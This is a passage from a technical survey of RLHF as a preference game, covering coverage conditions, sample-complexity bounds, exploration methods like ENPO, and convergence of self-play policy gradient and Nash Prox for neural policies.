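Overestimating how often C beats A makes B more common, because each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the last row, the estimate wrongly has A beating C. A then appears to beat both other responses, so the cycle disappears and the learner always answers A. With 25 comparisons of A and C, this happens about 15% of the time.

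To estimate all three probabilities to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, standard bounds require about 24,000 comparisons of each pair. A thousand responses form about 500,000 pairs, and estimating all of them this accurately would take about 42 billion comparisons. Learners therefore fit a model that can predict preferences for pairs nobody has compared. The theorems below usually assume that the learner picks P̂ from a finite set of M candidate functions and that the true preference function is one of them. The amount of data required then grows with ln M instead of the number of pairs. If the true function is outside the set, some error remains however much data the learner collects. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds with an explicit term for this error, but for learning from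 rewards and not for games.

### Why a fixed dataset must cover the rivals too

If the learner cannot collect more comparisons, data that cover the best policy's responses are enough for maximising a reward, but not for solving a game. When maximising a reward, a cautious learner can lower its estimates for responses with little data and still find the best policy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a short answer, a long answer and a refusal. Raters prefer the short answer to the refusal 80% of the time and the long answer to the refusal 70% of the time. The dataset has thousands of both comparisons but none between the short and long answers. The equilibrium is to always give whichever of these two answers raters prefer more often when comparing them directly. That answer appears in thousands of comparisons, but which one it is cannot be determined from the data. If the missing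 probability could be 0 or 1, every policy has an exploitability of at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

If we assume the Bradley–Terry model, we can infer the missing win rate from the two known ones. The known win rates determine the score difference between each answer and the refusal, and these differences imply that the short answer beats the long one 63% of the time. We can't make this inference for a general preference function.

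Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove the general version. They construct two games with two moves per player. The games agree on three of the four payoffs, and the fourth, which never appears in the data, is 0 in one game and 1 in the other. The equilibria differ, and no algorithm can guarantee a duality gap below 0.25 in both games, even with unlimited data. The data must contain an equilibrium policy paired with every possible opposing policy, a condition Cui and Du call unilateral concentration. They prove that no weaker coverage condition works for all games, though a particular game may need less.

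Under this condition, their algorithm's duality gap shrinks as √(C/n) for n samples, with further factors that depend on the size of the game. Here C is the largest ratio between how often such a pairing would produce two given responses and how often the data contain them. For responses A, B and C, with data spread evenly over the nine ordered pairs, this ratio is 4.5. If both responses in each comparison come from the reference model, and a rival response has probability 10⁻¹² under that model, the ratio is at least 10¹².

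Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show the same divide for language models. They measure how well the reference model's samples cover a policy π by the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the amount of data their algorithm χPO needs depends only on this average for the policy it competes with. χPO changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, to add a penalty based on the χ² divergence. This divergence grows with the probability ratio itself, whereas KL grows with its logarithm. For a policy that always gives a response with reference probability 10⁻¹², the KL divergence is 27.6 and the χ² divergence is about 10¹², so the new penalty is much larger for responses that the data barely cover.

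Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have this kind of guarantee for general preferences. But a self-play version of χPO has one under a condition they call local coverage, which is stronger than coverage of the best policy but weaker than unilateral concentration.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, give an offline algorithm for the regularised game. It fits P̂ by maximum likelihood and keeps every candidate function whose predictions on the dataset are close to those of P̂. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case payoff over all rivals and all remaining candidates. Such deliberate caution is known as pessimism. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's exploitability in the regularised game is at most

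4√(2C ln(M/δ)/n).

Here C is a ratio of errors instead of probabilities. It is the largest factor by which a candidate's squared error on comparisons between the equilibrium policy and a rival can exceed its average squared error on the data. With a million candidates, C = 10 and δ = 0.05, reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes about 54 million comparisons.

Ye and colleagues doubt that C is ever small for language models. They point out that in one published RLHF run, the trained model gave its responses on average more than e²⁵ times the probability that the initial model gave them, a factor of about 70 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, two models of the same family. These figures show that the distributions are far apart, but that doesn't necessarily make C large. Nobody has measured C directly, and it would be modest if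 the preference model generalised well enough to be accurate on responses that the data almost never contain.

Developers also cannot check unilateral coverage in advance, because it depends on the equilibrium they are trying to find. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, call this circular and replace the unknown equilibrium with the reference policy. The data must then cover comparisons between every response and the reference model's responses, a condition developers can test. This replacement introduces a factor of e^(2/β) into their bound for two players, which is about 500 million at β = 0.1.

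### How the penalty makes data go further

When the error bound is of order 1/√n, making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. In the regularised game, the bound can fall as 1/n, so the same improvement takes only ten times as much data.

The reason is visible in a short calculation. Let π̂ be the exact equilibrium of the estimated regularised game, and let b be the best reply to π̂ under the true preferences. Both have the form π_ref(y) exp(win rate of y against π̂, divided by β), rescaled. The only difference is that π̂ uses estimated win rates and b uses true ones. As in the proof that the regularised equilibrium is unique, the best reply's advantage is exactly β KL(π̂ ‖ b). If the estimated win rates against π̂ are off by at most e, the exponents differ by at most e/β, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the KL divergence by e²/(2β²). Therefore

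exploitability of π̂ in the regularised game ≤ e²/(2β).

The error e shrinks as 1/√n, so its square shrinks as 1/n. In the example with A, B and C, with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, overestimating C's chance against A by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025 produces losses of 0.0049, 0.0014 and 0.0004 respectively. Halving the error cuts the loss to between a quarter and a third of its previous value, whereas in the original game the loss roughly halved. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01, about 1,200 comparisons per pair now suffice instead of 24,000.

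This calculation needs accurate win rates against the learned policy, which may favour responses that the data cover badly. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, remove that requirement. Their algorithm fits P̂ by least squares and solves the regularised game for it, with no pessimism at all. They first show that the learned policy stays close to the true equilibrium π*_β. In a symmetric game, the sum of the absolute differences in probability is at most e/β, where e now covers only errors in win rates against π*_β. Errors in how the two policies' differences fare against each other cancel, since any gain for one player is a loss for the other. The data therefore need to cover only pairings of π*_β with arbitrary rivals, which is unilateral coverage again. The duality gap is then at most of order

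(1/β + 1/β³) · C ln(M/δ)/n.

Not requiring coverage of the learned policy introduces the cubic term, which is a hundred times the linear term at β = 0.1.

Zhang, Chen and Jiang also analyse self-play on the estimated game, using mirror descent with shrinking step sizes. After T updates, the final policy satisfies the same bound plus a computation error of order 1/(β√T). An earlier section showed that plain mirror descent with a suitable fixed step size converges exponentially, so the computation error need not be the main source of error for tabular policies.

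They describe their 1/n rate as the first for offline learning in such games. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, had already stated a rate of that order for general preferences, requiring the data to cover only a single policy. The penalty makes this possible, although the results of Cui and Du and of Huang and colleagues seem to rule it out. Every policy that could be a regularised equilibrium gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. Data that cover one such policy therefore cover all of them, with coverage worse by a factor of at most e^(2/β).

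The faster rate also applies only to the regularised game with β held fixed. Against a rival at KL distance D from the reference, the policy's exploitability in the original game is at most e²/(2β) + βD. The best choice of β reduces this bound to e√(2D), which is proportional to e rather than e², so the rate returns to 1/√n. The faster rate therefore fully benefits developers who value closeness to the reference for its own sake, but not those who use the penalty only to reach the original equilibrium.

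### Exploring an unknown game

Most self-play methods collect new comparisons as they train. In round t the learner has a policy π_t, requests comparisons and updates its estimate. The usual measure is regret against the true, unknown game:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [max over π' of P_β(π' ≻ π_t) − 1/2].

Here, Regret(T) is the sum of each policy's exploitability in the regularised game, whereas regret in earlier sections compared the learner with the best fixed response. Exploitability is convex in the policy, so the average policy's exploitability is at most Regret(T)/T. This bound is of order 1/√T when regret is of order √T, and of order (log T)/T when regret is of order log T.

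Fresh data alone do not solve the coverage problem, because the learner only gets comparisons of responses that its own policies produce. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent response W once in a billion samples. Raters prefer W to any other response 80% of the time and are indifferent among the rest. At β = 0.01, the regularised equilibrium answers W more than 99.9% of the time, because W's margin of 0.3, divided by β, multiplies its odds by e³⁰. A learner that starts at the reference model and samples from its own policy gets only ties, and so no signal to change the policy, until it samples W, which takes about a billion responses.

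Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that this problem can affect INPO, the mirror-descent method whose finite-sample analysis *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* left to future work. They construct a game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, INPO's duality gap stays above a constant for T rounds with n samples each, as long as 4n(T + 1) ≤ δe^(1/(4β)). At β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, INPO can use about 900 million samples without useful progress. With β raised to 0.1, the condition never holds, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem matters for the small penalties needed to approximate the original equilibrium closely.

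Ye and colleagues use a second policy to explore. In each round, the main policy plays the equilibrium of the currently estimated game, and the learner chooses an "enhancer" policy whose contest with the main policy has the most uncertain outcome given the data so far. Raters compare responses from the two, and the learner refits P̂. The number of rounds depends on the eluder coefficient d, which limits how often a learner that has fitted all earlier comparisons can still predict new ones badly. After about 2d rounds, each using on the order of d ln(dM/δ)/ε² comparisons, at least one of the main policies has exploitability below ε. With d = 10, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the stated constants give 20 rounds of 74 million comparisons each, if d does not grow with the number of rounds.

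This bound has no exponential factor, but the algorithm needs an explicit preference model and a minimax oracle, a subroutine that returns the exact equilibrium of any estimated game. It also has to find the most uncertain opponent among all policies. For language models, Ye and colleagues replace that search with a heuristic in which the main policy writes several responses and the winner of a small tournament among them serves as the enhancer's response.

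Wu and colleagues show that deliberate exploration is unnecessary if β is large. Their greedy algorithm compares a response from the current equilibrium policy with one from the reference, refits P̂ and recomputes the equilibrium. Its regret is of order e^(1/β) d ln(MT/δ). The penalty keeps each response's probability at or above e^(−1/β) times its reference probability, so ordinary sampling eventually reaches everything the reference can produce, but slowly. The factor e^(1/β) is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01.

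### Bilinear preferences

A structured preference function reduces what the learner has to find out. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each response by a known vector φ(y) of d numbers and assume that

P(y ≻ y') = μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y')).

Θ is an unknown d × d matrix whose entries change sign when rows and columns swap, and μ is a known increasing function, such as the logistic function, that turns the result into a probability. With d = 100, the matrix has 4,950 free entries, regardless of the number of responses.

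Unlike a single score, this model can represent cycles. Two features are enough for A, B and C. If the responses are at the points (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.3) and (−0.5, −0.1), and the margin of a response at (x₁, y₁) over one at (x₂, y₂) is x₁y₂ − x₂y₁, then A beats B by 0.3, B beats C by 0.2, and C beats A by 0.1, as in the game. The equilibrium mixture (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) is the one whose average position is the origin, so every response has a margin of zero against it.

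Lee and colleagues prove that when a learner plays the equilibrium of its estimated game, its exploitability is bounded by the squared error in Θ. The proof works for any strongly convex penalty, so the faster rate is not special to KL divergence. They assume that the responses' features vary enough in every direction, which a constant C_min > 0 measures. Up to logarithmic factors, greedy sampling then has regret of the smaller of

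d⁴ (log T)²/(β C_min) and d² √(T/C_min).

The first bound grows far more slowly but starts far higher. If we ignore unstated constants and set d = 10, β = 0.1 and C_min = 0.1, it becomes smaller only after about 8 trillion rounds. For high-dimensional features, Lee and colleagues also analyse a learner that explores first and then commits to one policy. Its regret is of order √(rT/β)/C_min², where 2r is the rank of Θ, so it depends on the dimension d only through C_min.

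### Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization

Nan and colleagues designed Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) to be as simple as INPO but without its exponential dependence on 1/β. Each round of ENPO has three steps.

1. It adds response pairs to a growing dataset, with one response from an earlier policy and one from an explorer policy. It estimates each response's win rate against the current policy from fresh comparisons.
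2. It fits the next policy to the mirror-descent update by least squares on those pairs. An extra term rewards the new policy for giving high probability to the current policy's own samples, which keeps the two close.
3. It chooses the next explorer. This is the policy whose responses would best expose a disagreement between the new policy and some alternative that the existing data do not rule out.

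The last step adds the exploration that INPO lacks, since the explorer can favour responses the current policy almost never gives. ENPO needs neither a minimax oracle nor a separate preference model. Its regret grows as √T, with a constant polynomial in 1/β. The theorem assumes a finite set of policies that contains the reference, the equilibrium and the exact mirror-descent update from any policy not already near the equilibrium. It also assumes that the log-probability ratio between any two policies is at most V/β for a constant V. The regret bound includes a coefficient similar to the eluder coefficient.

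However, T is the number of rounds, not comparisons. In round t, the algorithm re-estimates the win rate of every response in its dataset, which takes about t³ comparisons, so T rounds take about T⁴/4. An error that shrinks as 1/√T therefore shrinks only as 1/N^(1/8), where N is the total number of comparisons. If all other constants were one, an error of 0.1 would take 100 rounds and 26 million comparisons, and an error of 0.01 would take 10,000 rounds and 2.5 quadrillion comparisons. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the batch size.

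The second algorithm, BENPO, again uses the minimax oracle and an explicit preference model, and it searches for the most uncertain response to each prompt. But its regret is of order d log(MT/δ)/β, which is logarithmic in T and has no exponential factor.

| Method | Guarantee | Dependence on β | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, online | Error ε after about 2d rounds, with order d/ε² comparisons in each | No exponential factor | Minimax oracle, explicit preference model, search for the most uncertain opponent |
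| Wu and colleagues, greedy | Regret of order log T | e^(1/β) | Minimax oracle, explicit preference model |
| Lee and colleagues, greedy | Regret of order (log T)² or √T | 1/β in the stated (log T)² bound | Bilinear preferences, known features that vary in every direction |
| ENPO | Regret of order √T in rounds | Polynomial | Policy set that contains the mirror-descent updates, search for an explorer, about t³ comparisons in round t |
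| BENPO | Regret of order log T | 1/β | Minimax oracle, explicit preference model, search over responses |

Nan and colleagues list the bilinear result among those with an exponential dependence under a KL penalty, but the rate Lee and colleagues state has only a factor of 1/β.

For language models, Nan and colleagues replace the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes less compute but that the theorem does not cover. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with this version, DENPO, and with INPO. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with GPT-4o-mini as judge, INPO scored 53.7% at its default settings. With a step size eight times larger and a quarter of the penalty, INPO fell to 30.2%, below the starting model's 34.8%, while DENPO reached 58.3%. The pattern fits the theory, in which INPO performs poorly when β is small. But the step size and the penalty changed together, so the runs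 do not show that exploration made the difference. The training preferences also came from a reward model, which scores each response separately, so they contained no cycles.

### Solving the game when the prompt arrives

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. The mirror-descent method from *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, described earlier, does this. Best-of-Nash solves the same game between N sampled responses exactly, using linear programming and win probabilities from a preference model. It then samples its answer from the equilibrium.

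The guarantee depends on ε, the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the reference model, and on C, which is one over the reference model's probability of producing the rarest possible response. If the sample size N is at least 4C ln(2/ε), Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most 3εC in the original game, and the mirror-descent variant has a gap of at most 5εC. A sample of this size probably includes even the rarest response.

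With ten equally likely responses and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 212 samples, or about 22,000 comparisons, and guarantees a gap of 0.3. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can guarantee a gap below about 0.035 in this case, so better methods could improve the constant but not the dependence on εC. With a reward model, the corresponding error grows only with the square root of the coverage of the policy used for comparison. In a game, both players' responses may be rare, and each player contributes a factor of the square root of coverage.

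For unrestricted text, C is so large that the bound exceeds one, the largest possible gap. The experiments used 64 samples per prompt, which required 2,016 comparisons to produce each answer. On 100 prompts from each of three datasets, an AI judge compared these answers with the datasets' reference answers. Best-of-Nash raised the base model's win rate from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. On summaries, it matched a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO. Win rates against one fixed set of answers do not measure exploitability, which depends on the strongest opponent. Best-of-Nash can only choose from the sampled responses, so fine-tuning is still necessary when good responses are very rare.

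## From probability tables to neural networks: what gradient training keeps

Most convergence theorems so far are about tabular policies, but a language model shares its weights between responses, and gradient descent updates those weights rather than the probabilities directly. Some of the theory still applies. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the final policy of one simple self-play method converges, but their proof requires much stronger conditions than in the tabular case.

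### What shared weights break

The regularised payoff is concave in a player's probabilities, so a player facing a fixed opponent can reach the best reply by gradient ascent on those probabilities. The payoff is not concave in a network's weights. Suppose a toy network has two weights, a and b, and answers A with probability σ(ab) and B otherwise. With weights (2, 2) or (−2, −2), it answers A 98% of the time, but at their midpoint, (0, 0), it answers A only half the time. If raters prefer A, the midpoint is worse than both endpoints, which could not happen with a concave objective. The gradient at (0, 0) is also exactly zero, so training that starts there stays there. If 80% of raters prefer A, a rival that always answers A beats the stuck network 65% of the time.

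Shared weights can also prevent a model from representing the exact update. Suppose a model has one weight, which sets the probability of a long answer to every prompt. On half the prompts 70% of raters prefer the long answer, and on the other half 70% prefer the short one. Multiplicative weights would raise the probability of long answers on the first half and lower it on the second. Because this model has only one probability for all prompts, the two changes cancel and it stays at 50%. A rival that picks the length most raters prefer for each prompt beats it 60% of the time. A large language model can easily learn this distinction, but it may still be unable to represent the exact update for every prompt and response.

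The nested methods, including INPO, ONPO, MPO and COMAL, can also accumulate errors because developers solve each inner minimisation problem with only a limited number of gradient steps. In the update rule for the regularised game, each round keeps a fraction 1 − ηβ of the old log-probabilities, so a constant error of e per round can build up to roughly e/(ηβ), ignoring its effect on later win rates. Without the penalty, the accumulated error has no such limit. With η = 0.04 and β = 0.1, an error of 1% per round in the odds between two responses can grow to a factor of about 12.

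### The self-play policy gradient

The simplest alternative takes one gradient step on the game itself and then updates the opponent. Let μ be a frozen copy of the current policy. The learner wants to lower

J(θ) = P(μ ≻ π_θ) + β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where θ stands for all the weights. Write h(y) for log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)), the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of y. Since the average of ∇log π_θ(y) under the policy is zero, constants drop out and the gradient is

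∇J = average over y from π_θ of ∇log π_θ(y) · [βh(y) − P(y ≻ μ)].

Estimating it takes only two responses, y and y', both from the current policy, and one judgment. Let p = 1 if the rater prefers y and p = 0 otherwise. The estimate is

g = ½ [∇log π_θ(y) − ∇log π_θ(y')] · A, where A = ½ − p + β[h(y) − h(y')].

Each response is both the other's opponent and its baseline, which reduces the estimate's noise. Swapping y and y' changes the sign of both factors, so the two halves of the estimate have the same average. That average is ∇log π_θ(y) times the bracket in the formula for ∇J, up to constants, so the estimate is unbiased. The learner then moves the weights by −γg, where γ is the learning rate, and the new policy becomes its own opponent. Tiapkin and colleagues call this method Self-Play Policy Gradient (SPG).

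The same update comes from a squared-error loss. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a method for training directly on comparisons, and its online version draws both responses from the current policy. For each pair the loss is

[h(y) − h(y') − (p − ½)/β]².

The bracket equals A/β. If the gradient does not pass through the sampling of the responses, the gradient of the loss is

(2/β) [∇log π_θ(y) − ∇log π_θ(y')] · A = (4/β) g.

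Online IPO and SPG are therefore the same method with differently scaled learning rates. Tiapkin and colleagues credit Calandriello and colleagues (2024) with showing that the two gradients agree on average, and add that they agree for every sampled pair. (Their printed target for the loss is p/(2β), which matches this one if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1.)

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, 80% of raters prefer the first, and β = 0.1. A win gives a target of 5 for h(y) − h(y') and a loss gives −5. The average target is 3, so training settles when it has multiplied the odds of the first response by e³, or about 20, which is the same factor that the regularised equilibrium gives.

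### How sampling changes the update

SPG is not the same as multiplicative weights, even in a table. With a softmax table, where each response has a score and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score, the average SPG step changes the score of y by

γ π(y) [P(y ≻ π) − βh(y) − the policy's average of this difference].

SPG multiplies each change in a response's score by the response's probability, π(y), because it rarely samples rare responses. Mirror descent on the regularised game has no such factor. If a response has probability 0.001 and the bracketed term is 0.1, mirror descent with a step size of one raises the response's score by 0.1 relative to the average, while SPG raises it by 0.0001. Nested methods that sample from the current policy have a similar weakness. Ten inner steps may bring common responses close to their targets while barely changing rare ones.

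Zhou and colleagues remove the factor by changing how the loss samples its pairs. EGPO, their look-ahead method, draws y and y' uniformly from all N possible responses. It also draws a third response, y'', from the current or trial policy to serve as the opponent, because comparing y with y' would measure performance against a uniform opponent. The target becomes the difference between two judgments, y against y'' and y' against y'', divided by β. In a softmax table, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the score of y is then

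(4/N) [h(y) − P(y ≻ μ)/β] + c,

where μ is now the policy that supplies y'' and c is the same for every response. Multiplying by ηβN/4 gives exactly the mirror-descent step. EGPO's trial step and real step both take this form, so it never has to solve an inner minimisation problem, and the implementation matches the algorithm in the theorem, at least for a table.

Uniform sampling is useless for text because almost every string of tokens is gibberish. Zhou and colleagues aim for a uniform distribution over meaningful responses and approximate it by sampling from the current model with a temperature of 2 and a top-k of 10. At each position, the sampler keeps the ten most likely tokens and draws one with probability proportional to the square root of its original probability. Two tokens with probabilities 0.81 and 0.01 then have odds of 9 to 1 instead of 81 to 1. This flattens the distribution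 but leaves it far from uniform, and it excludes any response containing a token outside the top ten at its position.

With a probability table, the sampler affects the speed and path of training but not its fixed point, as long as every pair can be sampled. At the regularised equilibrium, h(y) − h(y') equals the target on average for every pair, so the gradient is zero under any sampler. The convergence theorem requires uniform sampling, so it does not cover the substitute sampler. The fixed point is also not guaranteed for responses that the top-k rule excludes.

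### A convergence theorem for parametrised policies

Tiapkin and colleagues analyse SPG with clipped gradients, where any A below −M is set to −M and any A above M is set to M. Their Theorem 1 makes five assumptions.

- A change in the weights of length d changes the response probabilities by at most Gd. The measure is the sum of absolute changes for each prompt, with a root-mean-square average over prompts.
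- J is L-smooth, so its gradient can't change faster than L times the change in the weights.
- J satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality up to an error: ‖∇J‖² + ε_PL ≥ 2mE, where E is the policy's exploitability in the regularised game. A policy that some rival can beat easily must have a large gradient.
- Any correction to the weights after a step does not increase exploitability.
- The gradient estimates have a bias of at most ε_grad, and averaging over a batch of B pairs reduces the variance of their noise in proportion to 1/B.

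The theorem assumes the PL inequality instead of concavity, so the objective can be non-concave, but its gradient cannot vanish while the policy is still exploitable. The theorem also requires βm ≥ G² because the opponent changes during training. The argument has four steps if we leave out ε_PL and second-order terms.

1. With the opponent frozen, a step with learning rate γ lowers J by about γ‖∇J‖².
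2. The opponent then changes too. This can add to exploitability at most half the distance the policy moved, times the policy's distance from its own best penalised reply.
3. The policy moves at most Gγ‖∇J‖. Exploitability equals β times the KL divergence between the policy and its best reply, so by Pinsker's inequality the distance between them is at most √(2E/β).
4. The added exploitability is therefore at most γG‖∇J‖√(E/(2β)). Since ‖∇J‖ ≥ √(2mE), this is at most a fraction G/(2√(βm)) of the gain in step 1.

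When βm ≥ G², the moving opponent cancels at most half the gain. With exact gradients and γ = 1/(2L), the theorem gives

E_t ≤ (1 − m/(4L))^t E_0 + 3ε_PL/(2m).

If L/m = 10, the first term halves about every 27 updates, but the second remains however long training runs. In the example model with a single weight for length, the gradient is zero while the policy still has exploitability E, so ε_PL must be at least 2mE. The guaranteed floor is then at least 3E.

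### How strong the penalty has to be

The condition βm ≥ G² is very hard to satisfy, even for a table. In a softmax table the smallest valid G² is one half. If the equilibrium gives N responses equal probability, expanding both sides of the PL inequality near it shows that m is at most β/N. The condition then requires β ≥ √(N/2), which is about 1.2 for three responses and 22 for a thousand. With a penalty of β, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is 2.3 for three responses and a change of less than 5% for a thousand. The experiments in earlier sections used penalties of 0.1 or less.

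Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the method needs this condition or only their proof does. The method doesn't need it near the equilibrium when the policy is a table. The payoffs there only rotate the scores around their equilibrium values, while the penalty pulls the scores toward those values, so the method converges for every β above zero if the steps are small enough. This local argument doesn't apply to runs that start far from the equilibrium or to neural networks.

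Noise increases the number of comparisons the guarantee requires. For a fixed objective, shrinking the learning rate γ averages out the noise. In this proof the noise also disturbs the best reply, which adds an error proportional to γ instead of γ², and shrinking γ can't remove it. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore let the batches grow, using about (t + 8L/m)/m comparisons at update t and a learning rate of order 1/(mt). With L/m = 10 and m = 0.4, roughly the largest possible value for three responses at β = 1.25, the thousandth update needs 2,700 comparisons and the first thousand updates need about 1.4 million in total. They call the growing batches intrinsic to the setting, but they prove only an upper bound. Near a stable equilibrium, standard theory for noisy iterations gives convergence with shrinking steps and fixed batches.

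The table shows how the requirements grow with the accuracy ε, leaving out logarithmic factors and the error from ε_PL.

| Setting | Updates | Comparisons | Extra comparisons to go from ε = 0.1 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax table, one prompt | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻² | 100 times |
| Many prompts, parametrised policy | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 times |

The rate is worse with many prompts because of clipping. The log-ratios in A can be very large when the reference gives some responses a tiny probability. With one prompt, the clipping threshold M needs to grow only as log(1/ε) to keep the bias small. With many prompts, the smallest reference probability varies by prompt, and the theorem assumes only that the squared logarithm of its inverse has a finite average, V. M then has to grow as 1/√ε, which increases the noise. If the inverse probability itself has a finite average, the better rate for one prompt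 holds again.

For text of limited length, both averages are finite but very large. A uniform reference over 20-token strings has V ≈ 47,000. With β = 0.1, a bias of 0.1 and gradients of log π with norm at most 1, the formula for M gives almost 19,000, although a rater's judgment changes A by only one.

### What a language model would have to satisfy

The toy network with weights a and b violates several of the assumptions, as the table shows.

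| Assumption | What it means for a network | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded change in probabilities (G) | No small change in the weights causes a large change in behaviour | At a = 0, the slope of σ(ab) in a is b/4, which has no limit as b grows |
| Smoothness (L) | The best direction for training does not change abruptly | The slope's own rate of change also has no limit as b grows |
| PL inequality (m, ε_PL) | Training never stalls at a policy that a rival can easily beat | The gradient is zero at a = b = 0 |
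| Harmless correction | Adjusting the weights after a step never helps a rival | Making no correction is harmless, but a softmax table needs one to keep probabilities from vanishing, which would make m zero |
| Controlled noise | No single comparison dominates an update | Log-ratios can be very large without clipping |

Keeping the weights in a bounded region would restore the first two assumptions, though perhaps with very large G and L. The PL inequality is harder to restore. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the assumptions hold for two classes of policy: softmax tables with a single prompt, and what they call Fisher-nondegenerate compatible parametrisations. In the second class, changing the weights in any direction must noticeably affect the policy, and ε_PL measures how far the model is from being able to represent the ideal update.

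Strictly speaking, the language model in their experiments is outside both classes. They trained it with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add the product of two small trained matrices to existing weight matrices. Doubling one of the small matrices and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, so changing the weights in some directions doesn't affect the policy. Ordinary transformers have similar redundancies. A version of the PL inequality that excludes such directions could still hold.

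Checking it on a language model would mean comparing the size of the gradient with the policy's exploitability. In the regularised game, the best penalised reply to π earns

β log(average over y from π_ref of exp(P(y ≻ π)/β)).

The terms in that average differ by a factor of up to e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, estimating it for a few prompts would take a lot of computation but be feasible. At β = 0.01, a response too rare to sample could determine the average. Even a successful check would cover only the policies measured, while the theorem requires one value of m for all policies training might reach.

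### A second anchor

Raising β satisfies the strength condition but pulls the equilibrium toward the reference. Tiapkin and colleagues avoid this with PP-SPG, which adds a temporary penalty, following the proximal-point idea from an earlier section. In stage k, each player's total penalty is β times its KL divergence from the reference plus α times its KL divergence from π_k, the policy at the end of the previous stage. SPG then solves this game approximately, and the solution becomes π_{k+1}.

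The two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty of weight β + α towards a geometric mixture:

anchor(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+α)) π_k(y)^(α/(β+α)).

Each stage is therefore an ordinary regularised game with a stronger penalty, and a large enough α satisfies the condition for any β. The extra penalty does not bias the result, because a stage that starts at the regularised equilibrium π*_β also ends there. Unlike COMAL, PP-SPG keeps the original reference throughout, so its target is the regularised equilibrium rather than the original game's.

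If every stage is accurate enough, the policies satisfy

KL(π*_β ‖ π_k) ≤ (1 + β/(2α))^(−k) KL(π*_β ‖ π_0) + 2ε_PP/β².

ε_PP measures how far from its exact solution a stage stops. At an exact solution, every response to a prompt has the same win rate once the penalties are included. ε_PP is the largest deviation from a common value for each prompt, squared and averaged over prompts. To keep the last term below 0.01, the deviation can be about 0.007 at β = 0.1 but only 0.0007 at β = 0.01.

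By Theorem 2, PP-SPG needs the same number of updates and comparisons as SPG, up to constant factors, and the result now holds for any β up to 1. Those constants matter because a larger α also slows progress between stages. With three responses and β = 0.01, the condition requires an α of at least about 1.2, and the bound on the KL distance then halves only every 170 stages. With a thousand responses, halving the bound takes about 3,100 stages. Each stage is a full run of SPG with growing batches.

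PP-SPG removes the condition on β, keeps the other assumptions, and adds the assumption that a small gradient in the weights implies a small deviation in the policy's payoffs. This ensures that solving a stage by gradient descent brings the policy close to the stage's equilibrium. Softmax tables and Fisher-compatible models satisfy the added assumption, but the toy network at (0, 0) does not.

### Nash Prox

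Nash Prox is the practical version of PP-SPG. It trains with the online IPO loss, but replaces h(y) with a weighted average of two log-ratios, one against the reference and one against a target network:

[β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) + α log(π_θ(y)/π_target(y))]/(β + α).

The target for the difference between two responses becomes (p − ½)/(β + α). After every update, the target network's weights move a fraction κ of the way towards the current weights, without waiting for a stage to finish. The target network is therefore an exponential moving average that lags by about 1/κ updates. Nash Prox uses this averaged network only to limit how far the policy moves, and the opponent is still the current policy, whereas Nash-EMA uses the averaged network as the opponent.

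Tiapkin and colleagues found that it helped to slow the target over time, with κ_t = 1/(ct + 1). At c = 0.3, the target starts by copying the current weights, but after 1,000 updates each update moves it only 1/301 of the way toward them. The values of κ over the first 1,000 updates add up to about 20, the equivalent of about 20 complete moves of the anchor. PP-SPG's theorem doesn't cover Nash Prox, because Nash Prox never completes a stage and averaging weights generally does not average the policies. The target network is a third model to store, although with adapters only the small matrices need another copy.

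### Tests in games with known win rates

Researchers can compute exploitability when they set the win rates themselves and the game has few responses. Tiapkin and colleagues built a game in which each prompt is an r × r matrix Θ_x with entries drawn from a standard normal distribution. Two fixed matrices, U and V, turn it into a score table S = UΘ_xVᵀ, and response y beats y' with probability σ(S_{yy'} − S_{y'y}). For r ≥ 2, no Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences. A neural network has to read each prompt and give a suitable mixture of responses to it, so the game tests generalisation across prompts as well as optimisation.

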